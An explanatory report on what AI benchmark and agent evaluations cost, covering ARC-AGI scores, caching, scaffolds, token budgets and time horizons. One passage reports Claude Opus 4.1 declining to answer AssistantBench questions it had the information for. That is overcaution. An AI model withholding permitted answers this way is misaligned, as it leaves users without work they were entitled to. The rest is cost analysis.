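ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the first benchmark but harder puzzles. In late 2025, the best single model scored 37.6% for $2.20 per task, according to a copy of ARC Prize's analysis on Longterm Wiki. A system from the company Poetiq, which called Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly to refine its answers, scored 54% for $30. Six months later a newer model did better than both with no refinement system around it. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives that model's results on ARC-AGI-2:

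| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | 54% | $30.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort, June 2026 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |

The two systems from 2025 used different models, so extra attempts don't account for all of the 14-fold difference in cost between them. Paying for refinement in late 2025 gave a lead that lasted about half a year. o3's lead on ARC-AGI-1 has also ended, and a score like its 87.5% now costs less than a dollar per task.

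ARC Prize could not score Opus 4.8 at max effort on ARC-AGI-2 because requests to the model kept timing out. Very long reasoning can therefore make a test impossible to finish even when the tester can afford to run it.

By July 2026, the leading models had passed 90%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 90.4% at max effort and 88.3% at high effort, at a "slightly higher cost" than earlier leaders, but gives no dollar amount. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says GPT-5.6 also scored above 90%, at a negligible cost per task.

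### Costs on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with unfamiliar games. The model has to work out how each game works by playing it, which can take hundreds of actions. Tests became expensive even when models scored close to zero. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% at a cost of about $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and went over the $10,000 limit on 55 games, after which ARC Prize said it would set a maximum cost for each game.

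The cost also affected how well the scores could be compared. In June 2026, ARC Prize changed its instructions to the models because GPT and Gemini models were replying with only an action. It did not retest the six models already tested under the old instructions, since that would have cost an estimated $40,000.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's scaffold, and 38.3% when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. Chollet accepted that developers may use different general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

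ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. Its standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider scaffold also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations with the developer's own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the whole run for both:

| Effort setting | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider: score | Provider: cost |
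|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The 12 runs are separate measurements of one model. Each cost more than $10,000, and the most expensive cost nearly $50,000. ARC Prize published them anyway, so it no longer follows its stated limit. Together the runs cost about $358,500 at list prices, more than the 1,024-attempt o3 run cost at its original price.

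If the test still has the 55 semi-private games it had in June, the best run cost about $342 per game. People who tested the games for ARC Prize earned about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

Spending more money on o3 raised its score, but GPT-6 Astra's max-effort run was its cheapest on both scaffolds and also its highest-scoring on the standard one. A likely reason is that a model finishes a game in fewer actions if it understands the game, and otherwise keeps playing and using tokens. On the games that Astra solved with both scaffolds at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens with the provider scaffold.

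## The cost of agent runs with many steps

ARC-AGI-3 is expensive partly because a model plays each game over hundreds of steps, and other agent tests are expensive for the same reason. A language model has no memory between calls, so at every step the scaffold sends it the instructions, the tool descriptions and the history of the run so far, and the tester pays for the model to read all of it again.

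### Rereading the history

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, some written by the model and the rest returned by its tools. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the hundredth. Over 100 steps, the total is:

**2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens**

The finished history is 200,000 tokens long, but the model processes 10.1 million input tokens during the run, equivalent to reading the full history about 50 times. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, this input costs $40.40. If the model wrote a quarter of the history, its 50,000 output tokens add $1.

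The cost of input tokens rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. A 200-step run uses 40.2 million input tokens and costs $160.80, about twice as much as two separate 100-step runs.

### Prompt caching

Prompt caching, the discount on text that a model has already processed, removes most of this cost. It applies when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rate of $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes with Opus 5.5, and $0.20 to read it back. In the example, the model stores each of the 200,000 tokens once and reads the other 9.9 million from the cache:

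| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without caching | 10.1 million | $4.00 | $40.40 |
| With caching: storing new text | 0.2 million | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| With caching: rereading old text | 9.9 million | $0.20 | $1.98 |
| With caching: total | 10.1 million | | $2.98 |

Caching cuts the input bill by 93%. It also adds a fourth token price, for storing text. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) includes this price in its formula for the cost of a run.

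Caching saves less when a command takes more than five minutes, because the stored text expires. Late in the run, storing 200,000 tokens again costs about $1, compared with 4 cents to read them from the cache. Anthropic will keep text for an hour at twice the normal input price, which would raise the example's total to $3.58. The longer storage is probably worth the extra cost when an agent runs long experiments.

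Discounts on cached input also vary between companies. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compare three scaffolds, or harnesses, for programming agents. They report that cached input costs 28.7% of the normal price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 3.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At a normal price of $4 per million tokens, rereading 9.9 million tokens would cost $11.37 at the first rate and $1.31 at the second.

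A scaffold that changes earlier text breaks the match with the cache, so the tester gets less of the discount. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that the openJiuwen scaffold took 94–99% of its input from the cache, while the others took 49–77%. With 49% of its input from the cache, the example run would cost about $21.60 instead of $2.98.

### Context compaction

A long run eventually fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. Context compaction lets the run continue by replacing older history with a summary, which the model usually writes itself.

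If the scaffold in the example compacts the first 50 steps (100,000 tokens) into a 10,000-token summary, the model reads 2.55 million tokens in the first half of the run, 100,000 to write the summary, and 3.05 million in the second half. The total falls from 10.1 million to 5.7 million. Without caching, the cost falls from $40.40 to $23.00, including 20 cents for writing the summary. With caching, it falls only from $2.98 to $2.35, because the text that compaction removes was already cheap to reread.

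A summary can also omit something the agent needs later. The agent may then have to reopen files, which reduces the savings.

The scaffold mini-SWE-agent keeps the full history without compacting it. In one of Liu and Han's runs, on 45 hard programming tasks with the model Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its tasks ended because the history no longer fitted in the context window. Claude Code and OpenCode, which compact the history, lost at most one task this way. However, they also failed most of those 11 tasks, so compaction probably led to few additional solutions.

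A related method shortens old tool results and leaves the rest of the history unchanged. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports an experiment in which this method had a large effect when the context window was small and almost none when it was large. The benefit will therefore probably be smaller for models with large windows, at least until runs become long enough to fill them.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

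*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of testing 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 agent runs, each on a single task, cost about $40,000 in total, an average of about $1.84 each.

The average cost of testing one agent on a whole benchmark ranged from $13 for ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, to more than $450 for Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites. Costs also varied widely within a benchmark:

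| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest evaluation | Most expensive evaluation | Highest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | $2.18, scored 2.6% | $779.72, scored 13.8% | 38.8% for $15.15 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | $2.05, scored 8.9% | $509.95, scored 42.2% | 51.1% for $412.42 |
| GAIA (questions that need tools) | 165 | $7.80, scored 32.7% | $1,686.07, scored 57.6% | 64.8% for $665.89 |

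List prices account for much of this range. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 188 times as much per output token. On AssistantBench, Opus 4.1 at high effort cost 358 times as much as Flash, so it must also have used about twice as many tokens. Opus 4.1 scored low there partly because of the benchmark's instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that it sometimes declined to answer even when it had the information it needed.

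On two benchmarks, a much more expensive agent did no better than a cheap one:

| Benchmark | Model and scaffold | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Online Mind2Web | Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5, medium effort, with SeeAct | 42.3% | $171 |
| GAIA | Claude Opus 4 with Open Deep Research | 57.6% | $1,686 |
| GAIA | o4-mini, low effort, with HAL Generalist | 58.2% | $73 |

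The more expensive agent cost 9 times as much on Online Mind2Web and 23 times as much on GAIA, with no visible improvement in score. The cheaper agents scored higher by about seven tasks out of 300 and one question out of 165, respectively, but these differences are too small to show that they were better. CORE-Bench Hard was the only benchmark on which Opus 4.1, the most expensive of the nine models, had a score that no cheaper agent matched.

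The cost also limited what Kapoor and colleagues could test. They left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half the cost of the entire project. They ran most evaluations only once, since eight repeats of each would have cost about $320,000. They also spent $1,000 on customer-service tests that they had to discard after finding that the scaffold's examples came from the test itself.

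The published costs for SWE-Agent, one of the programming scaffolds, are too high because they include cached text at the full price. At Opus 4.1's prices, the input in the 100-step example would cost $151.50 without caching and $18.60 with it, so this method can overstate input costs about eightfold.

The project's token count looks too low. Kapoor and colleagues report 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or about 115,000 per run. At $40,000, that would be $16 per million tokens, more than the input price of any of the nine models. The count probably leaves out much of the text that the models reprocessed.

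### The same model in different scaffolds

The pairs above differ in both model and scaffold, so they don't show how much the scaffold adds. The GAIA results include nine models or effort settings that ran in both Open Deep Research and HAL Generalist. Open Deep Research cost more in eight of the nine cases but scored higher in only three. These are four of them:

| Model | HAL Generalist: score | HAL Generalist: cost | Open Deep Research: score | Open Deep Research: cost |
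|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.4% | $131 | 37.0% | $415 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 54.5% | $59 | 55.8% | $185 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | $74 | 50.3% | $110 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | $273 | 57.6% | $1,686 |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the more expensive scaffold cost three times as much and solved about 32 fewer questions. The expensive scaffold seems to have been worth it for Opus 4, but the model's score of 30.3% in HAL Generalist is suspiciously low. It scored 64.8% in the same scaffold at high effort, so a technical fault may have spoiled the lower-scoring run.

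Longer reasoning can also make an agent cheaper to run, as with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. In Open Deep Research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $415 with reasoning off and $114 with it on, while the score barely changed (37.0% off, 35.8% on). With reasoning on, the model probably took fewer steps and so had less history to process.

Liu and Han made a more careful comparison, with seven newer models in three scaffolds and repeats for every model. The table gives the average cost per task on the 45 hard programming tasks for four of the models, from the first run where there were several:

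| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 |
| HY4-Preview | ¥2.86 | ¥4.13 | ¥2.41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 |

The choice of scaffold changed the cost by less than 10% for Opus 5.5 but more than threefold for GLM-5.3-Flash. In GLM-5.3-Flash's second run, the cost differed fourfold. Over both runs, the model solved 41 of 90 tasks in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost per solved task was ¥4.28 in Claude Code and ¥1.36 in OpenCode.

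Liu and Han trace the differences to what the scaffold sends with every step, what it keeps in the history, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. Over 100 steps, Claude Code's add 1.66 million input tokens, which would cost $6.64 at Opus 5.5's normal input price or about 40 cents with caching. Claude Code also keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so the model has more to reread at each later step.

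A scaffold with short instructions can still be expensive to run if the model takes more steps in it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though its instructions were the shortest.

*Finding the Right Fit* reports a similar effect on a test of command-line work, where Claude Opus 5 cost $323 in a scaffold called PI and $498 in OpenHands. The model made 3,888 calls in PI and 4,472 in OpenHands. It produced slightly more output in PI, so the saving must have come from input. The paper describes 119 million of the input tokens in PI as uncached, but at Opus 5's normal price of $5 per million, those alone would cost $595, more than the reported total. Either the count includes some cached tokens or the tests had a discount.

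The largest gaps are in token counts. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that tokens per solved task differed 40-fold between scaffolds, while upgrading the model changed the figure at most 1.3-fold. They treat this as roughly a 40-fold difference in spending. That estimate would be too high if most of the extra tokens were read from the cache, since a cached token can cost a twentieth or less of the price of a new one.

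*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations, found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks. The article attributes the difference to the scaffold, but it doesn't identify the models at the two ends of the range, so token prices may explain part of the difference. Liu and Han's threefold to fourfold gap is better evidence of how much a scaffold alone can change the cost, although they tested only three scaffolds.

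### Tests that need machines or expensive graders

Some tests require an agent to train models or reproduce research, so the tester also has to rent graphics processors. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates the costs of three of these tests, assuming $1.50 an hour for an Nvidia A10 processor and $2.50 for the more powerful H100. Dividing its figures by type of cost gives:

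| Test | Model calls | Machine time | Grading | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MLE-bench, with o1-preview | $2,800 | $2,700 | not included | $5,500 |
| RE-Bench | not included | $140–$840 | not included | more than $140–$840 |
| PaperBench, with o1 | $8,000 | $360 | $1,320 | $9,680 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev, with o1 | $4,000 | none | $200 | $4,200 |

MLE-bench tests an agent on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a data-science contest website. The agent has 24 hours and one A10 GPU for each competition, for a total of 1,800 GPU-hours. o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. A program scores the entries, so grading adds little to the cost. Testing six models three times each would cost about $99,000.

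A cheaper model would reduce only part of this bill. At Opus 5.5's prices, the same tokens would cost $810 even without caching, but processor time would still cost $2,700, more than three quarters of the total.

RE-Bench comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks. Its seven research-engineering tasks each allow up to eight hours on one to six H100s, so one pass through them uses between 56 and 336 H100-hours. The upper figure assumes six H100s for every task, so the true total is probably lower. METR also recorded 71 attempts by human experts at the same tasks. At up to eight hours each, these took up to 568 hours of skilled work, which a table of computing prices leaves out.

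In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with an A10 GPU for 12 hours per paper. Model calls cost about $400 per paper and make up more than 80% of the total. Grading is also expensive because a second model checks the work against 8,316 criteria, about 416 per paper. OpenAI's o3-mini can grade a paper for $66, or about 16 cents per criterion. Grading with o1 would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for the full test, twice as much as running the agent.

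OpenAI made PaperBench Code-Dev for groups that cannot afford the full PaperBench test. The agent still writes the code for each paper, but the test doesn't run it. This halves the cost of model calls and cuts grading from $66 to $10 per paper, because the grader has only the code to check.

The cheaper test, Code-Dev, measures how well an agent writes code that matches a paper's description, but not whether the code works. A program can look complete and still crash, take too long or produce results that contradict the paper. Finding and fixing these problems is much of the work of reproducing research, so a Code-Dev score cannot replace a score on the full test.

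ResearchGym tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning methods, with a limit of $10 in model calls per task. Running its five tasks three times would cost at most $150 in model calls, but could also take up to 360 hours of processor time, which would cost $540 at the A10 price.

### Time limits

Some agent tests take longer than a tester can wait, even when the tester can afford them. Kapoor and colleagues report that running a benchmark one task at a time can take weeks, and that they finished in hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. With 75 processors, a tester could complete MLE-bench in a day instead of 75 days, using the same number of processor hours.

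Running tasks in parallel doesn't make any single task faster, because an agent needs the result of one step before it can choose the next. A step that trains a model for 12 hours adds 12 hours to the run. More powerful processors may shorten the training, but they also change the test if its rules fix the amount of computation.

Paying for faster output saves time only while the model is writing. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 5.5 produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second at twice the token price. If an agent spends six hours writing and six hours waiting for its programs to finish, fast mode cuts the total from 12 hours to 8.4 at best. The bulk discount suits a set of independent questions, but a 100-step agent would have to wait for a new batch at every step. Anthropic does not offer the discount for the agent sessions it hosts.

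Account limits can also slow a test. At the time of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month, even for customers in its highest tier, so the $20,000 Online Mind2Web test would have taken four months without special permission. Companies also limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and many agents running at once quickly reach that limit. If the scaffold doesn't retry a rejected request, the scorer may count it as a wrong answer even though the model never had a chance to respond.

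Testers often limit how long a run can take, but stopping an agent early can lower its score. In Liu and Han's tests with Qwen3.8-27B, nine OpenCode runs on the hard tasks hit a 96-minute limit, and six of them failed. Claude Code had up to 10 hours. With the same 10-hour limit, none of OpenCode's runs timed out, but the number of tasks it solved changed by only one.

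## How large a token budget a test needs

An agent that runs out of tokens usually gets the same score as one that can't do the task. A larger budget makes it easier to tell the two apart, but it costs more, and past some point the extra tokens no longer change the score.

### Capability curves

A capability curve plots a model's score against the inference compute the tester allowed. One set of long runs is enough to draw it. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with a budget of 10 million tokens per run, and six runs succeed, after 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 million tokens. The model scores 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

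This curve is still rising when the test ends. Some of the four failed runs might have succeeded with more tokens, so 60% is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the last success had come at 3 million tokens, the remaining 7 million tokens per run would have produced no more successes, and the tester could be more confident that the score was close to the model's limit. METR (2026) describes reporting the score at such a plateau as common practice, but that method doesn't work if the curve never flattens.

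Separate tests at 1, 5 and 10 million tokens would need up to 16 million tokens per attempt, instead of 10 million for a single long run. However, METR points out that the two methods are comparable only if the agent doesn't plan around its budget. An agent that expects to have 1 million tokens may choose a quicker approach than one that expects 10 million. A curve drawn from long runs also can't fall, because a solved task stays solved, so it wouldn't show any harm from overthinking.

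### Testing far above the usual budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has drawn these curves for a range of benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each of the 398 tasks ten times, for a total of 23,880 runs. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the rest it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

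All the runs used the same simple scaffold, which compacted long histories and let the model submit up to 999 answers. A second model ended a run when at least three answers in a row meant the same thing. The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the one in the study and gives the average gain across the six models:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
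|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

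On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing. The large gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The FrontierMath result is less certain because it comes from only 12 tasks, all of them public, and newer models may have been trained on them.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the starting budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from the top of the usual range. For Terminal-Bench, that corresponds to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, although the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reported a gain of about 25% on the same benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results suggest that 1 million tokens is too few for these tests and that budgets above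 the usual maximum add little.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each model's score was still rising at the end of the test. They counted growth as weak if, over the last doubling of tokens, the score rose at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off before 5 million tokens.

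The threshold is low, though, amounting to 0.3 points over the last doubling. Two late successes among a model's 430 Terminal-Bench runs with or without feedback are enough to pass it, as is one among the 60 such runs on FrontierMath. Some of the curves that count as rising may therefore be nearly flat.

The study also reuses AISI's earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. One is a suite of 71 short tasks, on which all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, is one long exercise on a simulated company network, scored by how many of its 32 steps a model completes. Three of the five models tested on it were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high one.

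Newer models solved more tasks than older ones across the five main benchmarks and the short cyber tasks, and did so more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. They used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of the six. But a small budget can hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, because many of the tasks that only the new model can solve need long runs.

Readers of other evaluations often can't tell whether the token budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on the five main benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

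### What feedback and extra answers add

The models in the study also scored higher because they could submit more than one answer. The table shows the gain from a model's first answer to the best result it reached later in the run:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
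| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. It helped most on the exam, where a model that learns its answer is wrong can quickly try another. A person who asks a model an expert question usually can't tell it whether its answer is right, so the score with feedback overstates what the model would achieve in ordinary use. Feedback is more realistic for programming, because a developer can run tests on the code.

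The scores without feedback are also inflated, because a run counts as solved if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This assumes perfect selection among the answers, which also made pass@k higher than real scores in the tests of repeated attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues graded only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, but not on SWE-Bench Pro.

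Most runs stopped before the token limit. Without feedback, 34.5% of Terminal-Bench runs used up their budget, compared with less than 8% on each of the other benchmarks. The rest ended because the model kept giving the same answer. If the scaffold stops stalled runs, a high limit therefore costs less than it would if every run used its full budget. But the stopping rule may also have ended some runs that would have recovered, which would make a curve flatten too early.

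A tester can also divide the same number of tokens among several shorter runs. At the full budget, ten runs with a tenth of the tokens each did better than one long run on Humanity's Last Exam (60.6% against 41.7%) and HealthBench (78.4% against 50.1%), again assuming perfect selection. The other three benchmarks gained 3 to 6 points, but only near the full budget, because at smaller budgets each short run had too few tokens to finish the work. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split.

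All these results come from one general-purpose scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues consider them a conservative estimate of what extra tokens can do, because a scaffold built for a particular benchmark might use the tokens better.

### The cost of late successes

AISI had already found large gains from bigger token budgets on cyber tasks in work with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports results on a set of private tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

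The runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular limited its runs to 1,000 turns rather than a number of tokens. Those runs cost less than $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and a few approached $100.

A $60 run that used all 50 million tokens would cost $1.20 per million. Caching probably explains the low price. AISI counts reread text toward the budget at full weight. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also counts cached tokens, and argues that whether to count them matters little in very long runs. The context window limits how much a model can read at each step, so total tokens and uncached tokens eventually grow in proportion to each other.

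Even at an average of $10 per run, five runs of each of the 71 tasks in AISI's cyber suite would cost about $3,550 per model. *When Agents Slow Down* gives each agent five sessions of up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, for a total of up to 7 billion tokens per agent.

### Equal gains at rising prices

In AISI's tests, every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Doubling from 32 million tokens therefore takes 16 times as many extra tokens as doubling from 2 million, for about the same gain.

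AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the gain per doubling is constant, it must be about 5.4 points. The table prices this example at 20 cents per million tokens, so a full 50-million-token run costs $10, and assumes that every run uses its whole budget:

| Token budget | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
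|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 million | 5.0% | $0.40 | $8.00 | |
| 4 million | 10.4% | $0.80 | $7.70 | $7.40 |
| 8 million | 15.8% | $1.60 | $10.10 | $14.90 |
| 16 million | 21.1% | $3.20 | $15.10 | $29.70 |
| 32 million | 26.5% | $6.40 | $24.10 | $59.40 |
| 50 million | 30.0% | $10.00 | $33.30 | $104 |

Cost per success is the total price of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. The last column shows the extra cost of a larger budget divided by the extra successes it brings. At 50 million tokens, the average success costs $33, but each extra success gained by raising the budget from 32 million costs $104. Real runs would cost less than these figures because many stop when they succeed.

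### Choosing a budget by cost per success

Irregular proposed cost per success as a measure of whether a model is economical for a cyber task. This cost is high at very small token budgets because almost every run stops too early. It falls as more runs succeed, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

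AISI suggests setting the budget at the lowest point of this curve, which in the example is around 4 million tokens, at $7.70 per success. That suits a tester who wants the most solved tasks for their money. But at 4 million tokens the model succeeds only 10.4% of the time, about a third of its success rate at 50 million. A tester who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all needs a much larger budget.

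Repeating cheap runs does not always make up for their smaller token budget. Ten runs with 4 million tokens each cost $8. If the model has a 10.4% chance on every task, ten runs will solve about two thirds of the tasks. If it always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never the others, ten runs will solve no more than one run does. The cost per success across the whole suite is the same in both cases, so a tester also needs to calculate it for individual tasks. Repeating 4-million-token runs will never solve a task that always takes at least 30 million tokens.

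A model with lower token prices can also cost more per success. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a test of models that control robots, cost per success ranged from $11.20 to $93.30 across three models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the three but not the lowest cost per success. As on ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning effort made GPT-6 Astra cheaper to run, and its average cost per run fell from $11.80 to $10.00.

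### Longer tasks need more tokens

The time a skilled person needs for a task gives a rough idea of how many tokens an agent will need. AISI compared the two for 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, using the fewest tokens with which any tested agent completed each task. It reports that the tokens needed rose in proportion to human time. The task called The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. At 20 cents per million, 30 million tokens would cost $6.

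A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt.

AISI reports that the relationship follows a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, but doesn't specify which quantity the exponent applies to. It also gives examples. A task that takes a person a minute costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task costs millions, and a week's work costs billions. The table starts from 5,000 tokens for one minute and shows what different readings would imply for longer tasks:

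| Reading of the exponent | One hour | 40-hour week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| Tokens grow in direct proportion to human time | 300,000 | 12 million |
| Human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 | 1.7 million | 337 million |

Only the last row gives millions of tokens for an hour-long task, and it comes closest to billions for a week-long one. The exponent therefore probably describes how human time grows with tokens. A task ten times as long would then need about 27 times as many tokens if the exponent is 0.7, or ten times as many if it is 1.0, as AISI's main text implies. The examples fit the lower end of the range better, but they are too approximate to determine the exact exponent.

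Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that using more tokens on a longer task is different from spending more on the same task. If tokens rise in proportion to the time a human would need, the agent's cost stays at the same fraction of the human's pay, and a high cost reflects a long task. At some point, returns level off and each improvement takes much more computation. If human time instead grows as something closer to the 0.7 power of tokens, the agent's cost would rise faster than a person's even before that point.

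Human completion time is less useful for predicting how many tokens a single task will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with experts' estimates of how long each would take a developer. The rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The tasks probably covered a narrower range of lengths than AISI's, which makes any link harder to see. The comparison also counted all the tokens an agent used, including wasted ones, while AISI counted only those in the successful attempt that used the fewest.

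### How budgets change time horizons

Because small budgets cut off long tasks, they also lower estimates of a model's time horizon. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time, using budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

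The larger budget made the frontier's time horizon seven times as long. It also made progress look faster, since the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If a time horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one. Someone comparing time horizons from different testers could mistake a difference in budget for progress between models.

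A small budget can still be useful for comparing how much models can do with the same number of tokens. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens in an earlier report because, as METR quotes, success rates without it were too high to calculate time horizons. Estimating how long a task the models can manage with more tokens requires harder tasks as well as a larger budget.

### How budgets change rankings

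A larger budget can also change which model comes first. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models on mathematics and science questions at seven limits between 64 and 4,096 output tokens. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Token limit | Highest score | Second-highest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% |
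| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% |
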